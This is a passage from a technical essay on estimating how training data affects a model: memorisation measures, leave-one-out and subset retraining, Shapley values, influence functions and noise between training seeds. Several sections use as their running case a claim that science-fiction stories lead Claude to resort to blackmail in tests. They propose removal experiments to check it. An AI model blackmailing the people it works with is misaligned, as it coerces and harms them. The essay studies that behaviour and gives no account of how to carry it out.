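Because König and colleagues include ψ in their definition, an effect is specific to a particular training recipe. They cite research in which changing hyperparameters reversed conclusions about which data to select. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to keep the hyperparameters that suited the original data or retune them for the altered data. Keeping them isolates the effect of the data under the old settings. Retuning may be closer to what a developer would do, but the difference between the models then includes the effect of the new settings.

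Filtering can undo a removal without anyone noticing. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a story, and the deduplication software keeps only the first. If a researcher deletes the first copy before running the software, the second survives and the model still trains on the story. Deleting the first copy after deduplication would remove the story entirely. Checking that the final lists of batches from the runs with and without the removal differ only where the researcher intended would catch this error, as well as any accidental change in the data order.

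If the altered model writes some of the later training data, that data can't stay fixed. The recollection effect that Rege defines then includes the resulting change in the data.

### Many runs, one run or no new run

These assumptions become harder to satisfy as researchers can do fewer training runs. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) works through three cases for measuring memorisation. The treatment is a text's inclusion in the training set. The outcome is a score that tends to be higher for texts the model has trained on, such as the negative of the model's loss on the text. The average effect of inclusion on this score measures memorisation.

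With many training runs, researchers can run a randomised trial. They flip a coin for each example and train a separate model on a fixed dataset, adding the example only if the coin lands heads. The coin flips rule out confounding and guarantee overlap, and using separate models prevents one example's inclusion from affecting another's score. The estimate is the average score of the included examples minus that of the excluded ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and each group has 1,000 examples, a worst-case bound puts the estimate within about 0.19 of the true average effect at least 95% of the time. The typical error would be smaller, but even this guarantee requires 2,000 training runs.

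With one run, researchers flip a coin for each example and train a single model on the selected examples. Confounding is still impossible, but all the scores now come from the same model, which makes this a randomised trial with interference. The effect also has a slightly different meaning, because it is the effect of including an example when chance decides which others are present.

The estimate is right on average over repetitions of the experiment. But there is only one repetition, and if the model happens to be unusual, all the scores may be wrong together, however many examples there are. Even and colleagues deal with this by assuming that training is stable. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the expected loss on a new example by at most α, and the loss on any other training example by at most β. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the error with n examples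 is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \alpha\sqrt{n} + \beta\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01. If the full training set has a million examples and α is about one millionth, as it can be for regularised convex problems, the second term is only 0.0001. Deep networks aren't stable in general, although they are under some conditions, including smooth losses and early stopping. The β term is small for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model that sees each document once usually doesn't fit its data that closely, so its stability would need some other justification.

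Without a new training run, the researcher has a finished model, some texts that were in its training set and some that weren't. Comparing the two groups of texts is an observational study with both interference and confounding. A common comparison uses Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff date, which can differ in topic and style as well as in whether they were in the training set.

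Even and colleagues correct for such differences by giving more weight to excluded texts that resemble the included ones. A classifier estimates π(x), the probability that a text with features x is an included one, and each excluded text gets the weight π/(1 − π). With n₁ included texts, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{included}} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{excluded}} \frac{\hat{\pi}(x_i)}{1-\hat{\pi}(x_i)}\, Y_i$$

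Suppose that there are 100 included and 100 excluded texts, some plain and some technical, and that inclusion raises the score by 0.1 for both kinds:

| Kind of text | Included texts | Their score | Excluded texts | Their score | Weight of each excluded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Technical | 20 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

The included texts average 0.64 and the excluded ones 0.36, so the raw difference is 0.28, nearly three times the true effect. After weighting, the excluded texts average 0.54 and the difference is 0.10. Overlap matters because an excluded text with π = 0.99 would get a weight of 99, so one or two such texts could determine the estimate.

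Another estimator predicts from a text's features what it would score if excluded, and subtracts this prediction from each included text's actual score. A third estimator combines the prediction with the weights and converges on the right answer if either is accurate. Both estimators still require overlap.

To test the weighting, Even and colleagues set up cases where they could also make a fair comparison. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random included example scores higher than a random excluded one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't help distinguish included examples from excluded ones.

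| Test | Raw AUC | Weighted AUC | AUC with comparable excluded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with mostly clean pictures included and mostly noisy ones excluded | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Small language model fine-tuned on titles of Biden White House statements, with titles from Trump's second term excluded | over 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

They then studied Pythia-12b, a language model with a public training set, by comparing included and excluded texts from six sources. For scientific papers and computer code, the raw comparison suggested substantial memorisation, but weighting removed most of this apparent memorisation. Weighting made less difference for Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages, where the included and excluded texts differed less.

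The two controlled tests are good evidence that weighting can remove a large bias. The Pythia-12b results are harder to judge because there was no fair comparison to check them against. They agree with earlier research that found little memorisation of this kind in pretrained models. But the classifier worked from word counts, so weighting can't correct for differences that word counts don't capture.

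### Comparing changes over time

Lesci and colleagues, in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, also measured memorisation without a new training run, but they used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The outcome they measured is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text. It is usually negative, and a higher value means the model predicts the text better.

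They could have subtracted the log-likelihood of held-out examples, which the model never trains on, from that of the trained examples. This works if chance decided which examples to hold out. It can fail if, for instance, the developers removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set. The difference-in-differences estimator compares how much each group changed:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

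Here g is the training step that uses the examples, g − 1 is the checkpoint just before it, c is a later checkpoint, ∞ marks the held-out group, and Ȳ is a group's average log-likelihood. For example:

| Group | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained examples | −3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Held-out examples | −2.6 | −2.3 | +0.3 |

The model improved by 0.3 on text it never trained on, so the estimated effect of training is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Comparing the groups only at checkpoint c would give 0.1, because the trained examples were harder for the model to begin with.

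The estimator assumes parallel trends, meaning that without step g, the model would also have improved by 0.3 on the trained examples. If it would have improved on them by 0.5, the true effect is only 0.3. Duplicates might also break the assumption. If the held-out texts have near-copies in later batches and the trained texts don't, the model will keep improving on the held-out texts because of those copies, and the estimate will be too low. One check is to plot the model's performance on both groups before step g, when it has trained on neither. If the lines already diverge, parallel trends are doubtful, but parallel lines before step g don't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without it.

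It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on an example has no effect before it happens. This is almost guaranteed to hold if the model sees each example once, but fails if the same text appeared in an earlier batch. The Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied went through their data about one and a half times, and the main analysis stops at the end of the first pass.

Interference is still present. If the model also learns something from the batch that helps equally with held-out text, that improvement appears in both groups and cancels out. The estimator therefore misses anything general the model learns from the batch, which would be the effect of interest in an investigation of blackmail.

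The result is an average for the batch because the held-out group only shows what would have happened on average. Suppose a batch has two examples, on which the model improved by 1.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the held-out group's average improvement of 0.3 from each suggests effects of 1.1 and −0.1. But the model might have improved by 0.6 on the first anyway and not at all on the second, making the true effects 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs average 0.5, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

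Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect on their own text. The most recent batches had the largest effects. Since each estimate used only a sample of the text, some small effects probably went undetected.

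Other methods have no comparison group and have to assume or calculate the missing outcome. An extraction test, for example, counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this assumes the model couldn't have done so without training on the text, which is reasonable for a long and unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one. Influence functions assume that the loss is convex and that training has converged. Trajectory methods, which follow an example's effect through the training steps, assume that the model responds smoothly to changes in the data weights.

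The table below shows where these methods' assumptions differ. All the methods also require a single version of removal and a fixed recipe.

| Method | Interference | Confounding | Overlap | Further assumptions | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, random inclusion | None between runs | Ruled out by coin flips | Guaranteed | None | Average effect of inclusion |
| One run, random inclusion | Present | Ruled out by coin flips | Guaranteed | Stable training | Average over the randomised examples |
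| No new run, weighting | Present | Absent only if the features capture every relevant difference | Necessary for every kind of included text | Stable training, accurate inclusion probabilities | Average over the included examples |
| Difference-in-differences | Present | Constant differences cancel | Held-out group necessary | Parallel trends, no anticipation | Average over a batch |
| Comparison at a filter's threshold | Present | Negligible close to the threshold | Unnecessary | Outcomes that vary smoothly with the filter's score | Average close to the threshold |
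| Extraction test | Ignored | No comparison group | Not applicable | No completion without training on the text | Memorisation of one text |
| Influence function | Other examples stay fixed | No comparison group | Not applicable | Convexity, convergence | Effect of one example |
| Trajectory method | Other examples stay fixed | No comparison group | Not applicable | Smoothness in the data weights | Effect of one example in one run |

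## What retraining costs, and which removals to run

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples and one training run takes four minutes on one GPU. Removing each example in turn and retraining once takes 200,000 minutes, or about 139 GPU-days. Using ten seeds per removal, to average out some of the run-to-run noise, raises this to about 3.8 GPU-years. The runs are independent, so someone with 100 GPUs could finish in about two weeks.

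Small models can take even less compute to retrain. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on one A100 chip. If training on all 50,000 pictures takes twice as long, retraining 50,000 times, with a different picture left out each time, would take about 20 GPU-days.

Retraining language models takes far more compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours to train. At that rate, leaving out 1,000 documents one at a time would take 1,000 chips more than two years. Doing the same for every document in a training set of 100 million would take 100,000 chips about 2,300 years.

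These figures cover only single removals. A set of N examples has 2^N subsets, so training on every subset of just 20 examples would take eight years at four minutes per run. The 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs, and retraining without each pair in turn would take about 9,500 years. A researcher therefore has to choose which removals to run, and single examples are often a poor choice even when removing each one is feasible.

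### When either of two examples is enough

Let A and A′ be two copies of a document, either of which is enough to teach the model a fact, and let the behaviour measure be 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both makes the model lose the fact. This is interference at its most extreme. The opposite case is also possible, where the model learns something only by combining two documents:

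| Removal | Effect if either document is enough | Effect if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | −1 |
| A′ alone | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | −2 |
| A and A′ together | −1 | −1 |

An example can contribute to training and still have a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the effect measures only the difference the example makes given everything else in the training set. In the two-parameter model from earlier, each step on example B halved the distance between θ₂ and 1. Suppose the training set contains two copies of B. In the first pass, one copy moves θ₂ from 0 to 0.5 and the other moves it to 0.75. After ten passes, θ₂ is 0.999999. Without one of the copies it would have been 0.999, and without both it would have stayed at 0. Each copy moved θ₂ a long way, but its leave-one-out effect is only about −0.001, because the other copy alone would have moved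 θ₂ almost as close to 1.

Someone who can delete only one document needs to know whether removing it would change the model. Contribution may matter more to an author who says a model learned from their book. If ten books contain the same material, a developer could truthfully tell each author that removing their book would change nothing, even though removing all ten would change a lot.

When a training set contains two copies of an example, adding one back can reveal an effect that removing one would miss. The researcher trains one model with neither copy and another with just one. If the single copy restores the behaviour, it was sufficient, although it was not necessary while the other copy was present.

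### Single effects in larger training sets

Larger training sets probably contain more examples that can stand in for one another, so we might expect the effect of removing any one example to shrink as the data grows. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) found this pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

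One study avoided retraining by building each image generator from several models, usually 22, and averaging their predictions. Each model trained on about half the data. To remove one source, such as a picture or all the work of one artist, the researchers switched off every model that had trained on it and generated the image again from the same starting noise. They assigned sources to models so that removing one source never completely removed another. With 22 models, this works for up to 705,432 sources.

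For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any single source could make. Across 23 generators with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, this change tended to be smaller when the training set was larger. With another generator, which drew handwritten digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 images stayed exactly the same whichever of 190 groups of training images they removed, although the generator could not have drawn those 14 without training data.

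Switching off models differs from retraining, however, because it removes half of the generator, so the image can change for reasons unrelated to the source. Some of the downward trend may also come from models agreeing more with one another when they are trained on more pictures. Dai and Gifford compared their method with actual retraining in two ways. First they removed a whole class of pictures, such as every example of one digit, and both methods generally made that class rarer to a similar degree. Then they removed single pictures from training sets of only 384, and checked how often the most influential training pictures included one that looked like the generated image. They did for 272 of 1,024 images with their method and 283 with retraining, compared with 159 expected by chance. Both results are reassuring, but neither tests whether individual effects shrink as the training set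 grows.

### Retraining on random subsets

Retraining on a random subset leaves out many examples and can help estimate the effect of every example in the dataset, whereas retraining without one example is informative only about that example.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this idea to measure memorisation. Estimating it directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million runs, or 38 GPU-years at four minutes each. They trained models on random subsets containing 70% of the data instead, and estimated

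$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \in S) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \notin S)$$

where S is the random subset and P is the share of models that label example i correctly. They used 4,000 runs each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, two sets of small pictures, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million larger ones. With 4,000 runs, about 2,800 models train on any given example and 1,200 don't, so the standard error is at most about 0.017. Adding more examples to the dataset doesn't increase the number of runs required for this precision.

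If P is instead the share of models that label a given test picture correctly, the same formula estimates example i's influence on that picture. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of one training picture and one test picture in which the model had memorised the training picture, and training on it raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test pictures, most of which depended this strongly on only one training picture. A single training picture can therefore have a large effect even in a large dataset, at least for pictures with few others like them.

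This estimand differs from the leave-one-out effect because it averages over training sets that lack 30% of the data. Including one of the two copies of a document makes a difference only if the other is absent, which happens 30% of the time, so each copy has an effect of 0.3 instead of 0.

Ilyas and colleagues used random subsets to predict the outcome of training on any subset. Their datamodel, for one test input, is

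$$\hat f(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where S is the set of training examples and wᵢ is the weight of example i. They trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data, which took about 59 GPU-days, and recorded the hard margin on every picture. They then fitted the weights by regression, with a penalty that sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, 300,000 runs gave worse predictions than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty.

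Each weight is roughly the average effect of including the example in a random half of the data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that Feldman and Zhang's estimate is a rescaled datamodel fitted without the penalty, given 50% subsets and unlimited runs.

A sum of weights is a very simple description of neural network training, but it predicted the effects of real retraining well. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures from CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98, though some of this may come from differences between large and small groups. For a fifth of the test pictures, removing fewer than 40 training pictures chosen using the datamodels was enough to make the average model wrong. The best alternative method they tried needed more than 600. They estimated these groups for 300 test pictures, and for over 90% of them, the model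 got the picture wrong when retrained without the group.

The size of the subsets determines which effects a datamodel can detect. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. A large subset almost always contains so many similar planes that no single picture seems to matter. Small subsets sometimes lack nearly all of these planes, and the regression then divides their combined effect among them. But small subsets are worse for an unusual picture that depends on two or three training examples, because those examples are nearly always missing. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also trained on 10%, 20% and 75% of CIFAR-10, for more than three million runs in total.

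### Dividing the credit

Someone who wants to pay people for their data might prefer a method that always divides the whole effect among them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, argue that leave-one-out effects are not an equitable way to value data, and propose the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and the full dataset D has n examples, the value of example zᵢ is

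$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z_i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S \cup z_i) - V(S)\right]$$

We can get the same number by adding the examples one at a time, retraining after each, and averaging the improvement from example i over all possible orders. In every order, the examples' improvements sum to the difference in performance between training on all of them and training on none.

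Whichever of the two copies comes first in the order raises the measure from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. These values don't predict the effect of removing one copy, though they seem to divide the credit fairly. They also don't distinguish redundancy from dependence. If the model needs both documents, whichever comes second gets all the credit, and each value is again 0.5.

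In general, computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note that this often takes exponential time, and develop approximations. A simple approximation is to average over a sample of random orders, but a single order of 50,000 examples requires 50,000 training runs and gives only one observation per example.

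The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z_i}\left[V(S \cup z_i) - V(S)\right]$$

Nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value is close to the average effect of including an example in a random half of the data. Researchers can estimate it from the same runs as a 50% datamodel. With 4,000 runs and an outcome between 0 and 1, the standard error of each example's estimate is at most about 0.016. Feldman and Zhang compare their 50% estimate to the Shapley value, but the average they describe is the Banzhaf value because it weights all subsets equally.

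The next table extends the duplicate example to ten copies, any one of which is enough. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent.

| Method | Effect of each of 2 copies | Effect of each of 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Random 70% subsets | 0.3 | 0.00002 |
| Random 50% subsets, or Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Random 10% subsets | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.1 |

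Random subsets of 50% or 70% help with pairs but miss the effect of the ten copies almost as completely as leave-one-out does. The Shapley value still divides the credit equally, but this means that someone who submits nine copies of another person's document receives nine tenths of its value.

The Shapley value also gives every size of training set equal weight, so sets with less than a tenth of the data get a tenth of the weight. This weighting may be acceptable for valuing data, but it is harder to justify for explaining why a large model resorts to blackmail, because a model trained on a tenth of the data might never do so.

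### Whether single effects add up

A researcher can predict the effect of removing any group from measured or estimated single effects only if those effects add up. The two copies show that this can fail completely, but how often it fails in practice is an empirical question.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether adding up the influence-function estimates for a group's members predicts the effect of removing the group. They used logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and chose most groups to have similar members. They then compared each group's sum with the effect measured by retraining without that group. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the size of the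 effect, sometimes by a lot. For simple models, then, adding single estimates seems a good way to decide which groups to test but a poor way to predict how large the effect will be.

The underestimation has a simple explanation in linear regression. Suppose that the training set is 12, 12 and 3, and that the model again predicts the mean, which is 9. Removing one 12 lowers the prediction to 7.5, an effect of −1.5. Removing both lowers it to 3, an effect of −6, which is four times as large. Once one 12 has gone, the other makes up half of the data instead of a third, so removing it does more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general formula for c identical copies:

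$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

Here h is the leverage of a copy, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own value. In this case h is 1/3, so the ratio is 2 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 4. The ratio is always greater than c. With ten copies among 10,000 numbers, it is only 10.01, so the effects nearly add up. If ten copies each have a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91. How far the ratio exceeds c therefore depends on the group's share of the relevant evidence, which can be large even if the group is a tiny part of the dataset.

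Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, where removing two examples together has a smaller effect than removing just one of them, even though each has a positive effect on its own. With either problem, picking the examples with the largest individual effects can fail to find the most influential group.

One remedy is to remove the most influential example, retrain, score the remaining examples again and repeat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, this found groups with more influence than scoring once did. Finding a group of 50 with five models per step takes 250 training runs, or about 17 hours at four minutes each. The method can still miss a cluster of similar examples if the most influential single example lies outside it, because it never puts back the first example it removes.

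Another approach is to estimate the interactions. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples. Let sᵢ be the estimated change in the parameters when example i is removed. The effect of removing a group G is then approximately

$$\sum_{i \in G} \nabla B^\top s_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in G} s_i^\top H_B\, s_j$$

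where ∇B and H_B are the slope and curvature of the behaviour measure at the trained parameters. The first sum is the usual additive estimate. The second corrects it when two removals push the parameters in related directions and the behaviour measure is curved.

Heo and colleagues tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. The additive estimate's rank correlation with the actual effects ranged from strong to nearly zero. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. This suggests that ignoring interactions caused much of the error, though inaccurate single estimates probably contributed too.

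The correction still adds up the changes in the parameters, so it can miss amplification in those changes. In the example with 12, 12 and 3, the behaviour measure is the parameter itself and has no curvature, so the pairwise term is zero and the correction captures none of the amplification.

Interactions also matter when choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Random selection gave an average score of 63.0. The additive method, which takes the examples with the best individual estimates, gave 57.3, and including the pairwise term gave 66.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the additive method gave 19%, compared with 47% for random selection. It may have done worse because it selected too narrow a range of examples, since in experiments on small image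 datasets it chose examples from only a few classes.

Good results on random groups don't contradict any of this, because tests on random groups rarely involve redundancy. For a fixed training run, Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data by adding single-example estimates, with rank correlations of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model. But a random 1% contains both members of a given pair only about once in 10,000 draws.

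Documents can also be the wrong unit to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic text from a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then improved the scoring and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Since the second experiment changed both the scores and the intervention, it doesn't show how much targeting tokens instead of documents helped by itself.

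### Small models and simulated retraining

If removing data affects a small model in the same way as a large one, researchers can run most removals on the small one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on different data distributions. The small model used 175 times less computation, but its test losses correlated highly with those of the large model. The strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the size of the small model.

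If a proxy model needed 1/175 of the compute, a 20,000-hour run would take about 114 hours, and a researcher could test 175 removals with the compute of one full-size run. But Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole data distributions, which differ much more than two training sets that differ by one document. They also measured loss, and a small model may not be capable of the behaviour in question. A 57-million-parameter model can't plan blackmail, so testing the science-fiction claim would require a larger proxy or a simpler measure, such as the probability the model assigns to a sentence in which an AI betrays someone.

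In other studies too, whether a small model's results hold for larger models depends on the behaviour. The tokens that Coalson and colleagues chose with their 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters, although only on the same collection of text. In Lesci and colleagues' study of Pythia, by contrast, the smallest model showed no lasting memorisation while larger ones did, so small models would be misleading about which texts a large model has memorised.

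Retraining only part of a network also saves computation, but it can fail. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then trained just the last layer on each random subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples. The earlier layers had already trained on every example, so removing one from the last layer's data left most of its effect in place.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) replaces the retrained models with small adjustments to a finished language model. It assigns each training example to several random subsets and learns one adjustment per subset. Each adjustment uses the model's internal activations to change its output scores, and is trained to improve predictions on the subset while leaving predictions on other text mostly unchanged. For a new query, the method applies each adjustment in turn and records the change in loss. A regression like the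 one in a datamodel then divides these changes among the individual training examples, assuming that only a few matter.

In Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples. Ordinary regression can't find 11.4 million weights from 1,000 measurements, but they prove that the weights can be found if few enough are nonzero and the subsets overlap in a suitable way. On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods compared and was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives.

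The proof also requires that effects add up, and Dagli and colleagues train the adjustments to behave additively, so STRIDE is unsuitable for detecting redundancy. Its adjustments imitate extra training on a subset, starting from a model that has already trained on it. This is closer to increasing the subset's weight in a trained model than to retraining from scratch without it, and the two can differ greatly. STRIDE seems most useful for finding candidate documents, whose removal a researcher can then test by retraining.

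### Choosing removals for the science-fiction claim

The claim about Claude concerns a large category of documents, so the most informative single removal is the whole category. The comparison should include a model trained without the same amount of randomly chosen text, since removing any large amount of data may change the behaviour.

If removing all the science fiction does reduce blackmail, the next step is to split it in two and train without each half in turn. With the original and the full removal, that makes four training sets. Training on all four with one seed each would take 80,000 H100-hours in total for models the size of Tice and colleagues', or about 460 for a proxy that needs 175 times less compute. Near-copies and retellings of the same story should go into the same half, because otherwise the versions left in one half can make up for those removed with the other.

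Suppose the original model resorts to blackmail in 40% of tests, and the rate is 39% without the first half of the stories, 38% without the second half and 15% without both. The stories are then largely redundant. Filtering out half of them would achieve little, and a list of the most influential individual stories would be misleading even if it were accurate. If the rates were 16%, 39% and 15% instead, nearly all of the effect would come from the first half, and splitting that half again would make sense.

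If removing the whole category changes nothing, it is still worth retraining without each half separately when there is enough compute. Stories about treacherous machines might encourage blackmail while stories about loyal ones discourage it, and the two effects could cancel. Splitting the stories by how the machines behave would reveal this, but a random split would probably put some of each kind in both halves and miss it.

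## Separating the effect of data from the randomness of training

Training one model on each of these four sets would produce four blackmail rates, say 40%, 39%, 38% and 15%. A different seed might have changed each rate by one percentage point or by ten, and we can't tell which from one run per set. Before attributing a difference to the stories, a researcher needs to know how much the rate varies between runs on the same data.

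### Where the noise comes from

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists random starting parameters, data shuffling, data augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as cropping a picture) and low-level operations on the graphics chip. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. A researcher can hold all of these fixed, but there are complications:

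| Source | How to hold it fixed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | Reuse the seed, or save the parameters and reload them | Little, if the architecture is the same |
| Data order | Save the list of batches and give the removed example a weight of zero | Reusing the seed on a shorter list shuffles it differently |
| Augmentation and dropout | Give each example and step its own random numbers | If everything draws on one stream of random numbers, removing an example shifts all the later draws |
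| Order of arithmetic on the chip | Switch on deterministic settings | Another type of chip may still give different results |

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total because it rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits each operation among thousands of parallel threads, whose results can arrive in a different order each time. Deterministic settings in cuDNN, a widely used library for these operations, prevent this variation but make training about 15% slower. No seed controls the order, so if the original run left these settings off, nobody can reproduce its order of additions afterwards.

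These settings also make runs match only when they use the same type of chip. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of chip, such as Nvidia's H100 and V100, can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions. A team that repeats an old run on new hardware may therefore get a different model from the same seed and data.

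Very small changes in data order can alter attributions. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two pictures of the digit 1. Common attribution methods gave one of these pictures a high score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. These scores are estimates, so the change may come from the methods as well as from the picture's actual effect.

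Fixing a source of noise makes the estimated effect more precise but less general. If every run starts from the same parameters and only the data order varies, the result is the average effect for that starting point, which may differ from the average for another.

Noise can also hide how good a prediction is. In the split of prediction error that Ilyas and Engstrom use, the variance between seeds is the part that no method can reduce. If we compare a prediction f̂ with the average of R independent runs instead of with a single run, this part shrinks:

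$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - \bar f_R)^2\right] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{R}$$

Suppose that when a model is trained without a particular example, its loss averages 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and that a method predicts 2.03. If the prediction is compared with a single run, the expected squared error is 0.0009 from the method plus 0.01 from the randomness of training, so even a perfect method would reduce the error by only 8%. If it is compared with the average of 100 runs, the randomness contributes only 0.0001, and a perfect method would reduce the error by 90%.

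### Measuring the noise by retraining

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the noise with the effects of single examples. They treated a trained model as a random draw from the models its dataset could produce, which makes a leave-one-out effect a random quantity with a mean and a variance. They used very small datasets and a network with two convolutional layers so that they could remove each training image in turn.

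They trained ten models with each training picture and ten without it, and saved each model at five points near the end of training, which gave 50 saved models with the picture and 50 without it. For every pair of a training picture and a test picture, they tested whether removing the training picture changed the average loss on the test picture. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the removal has no effect, and researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

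| Training pictures | Test pictures | Mean p-value, starting parameters vary | Mean p-value, only batch order varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from three MNIST classes | 900 | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often overshadows the effect of a single example, and that starting parameters contribute more noise than batch order. The difference may be small for CIFAR-10, because their appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for what seems to be the same experiment.

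The test compares each of the 50 models trained with the picture to each of the 50 trained without it, and treats the 2,500 differences as independent even though they come from only 100 models. Even if those models were independent, the correct standard error would be about seven times the one used in the test. If the picture had no effect, the test would return a p-value below 0.05 about 78% of the time, and the mean p-value would be about 0.09 instead of the 0.5 expected from a valid test. Counting five checkpoints from one run as five separate models understates the noise further. The figure of 0.025 is therefore weak evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that almost every MNIST training picture consistently influenced every test picture.

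The other means have the opposite problem, since they are well above 0.09 and one is above 0.5. This may be because the runs with and without a picture shared their starting parameters or their shuffles, which the test does not account for. Suppose half of the seeds lead to a loss of 1 and half to a loss of 2, and removing the picture always adds 0.001. The test would give a p-value of 0.94, even though the effect is the same for every seed. A p-value can therefore be high just because the effect is small compared with the differences between seeds.

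A better test would average the five checkpoints of each run, take the difference between runs with the same seed, and analyse the ten differences. Without those results, we can't tell from the published averages how many of the effects are real. The averages do suggest that most of the effects are small compared with the variation between seeds, which matters to anyone comparing two separately trained models.

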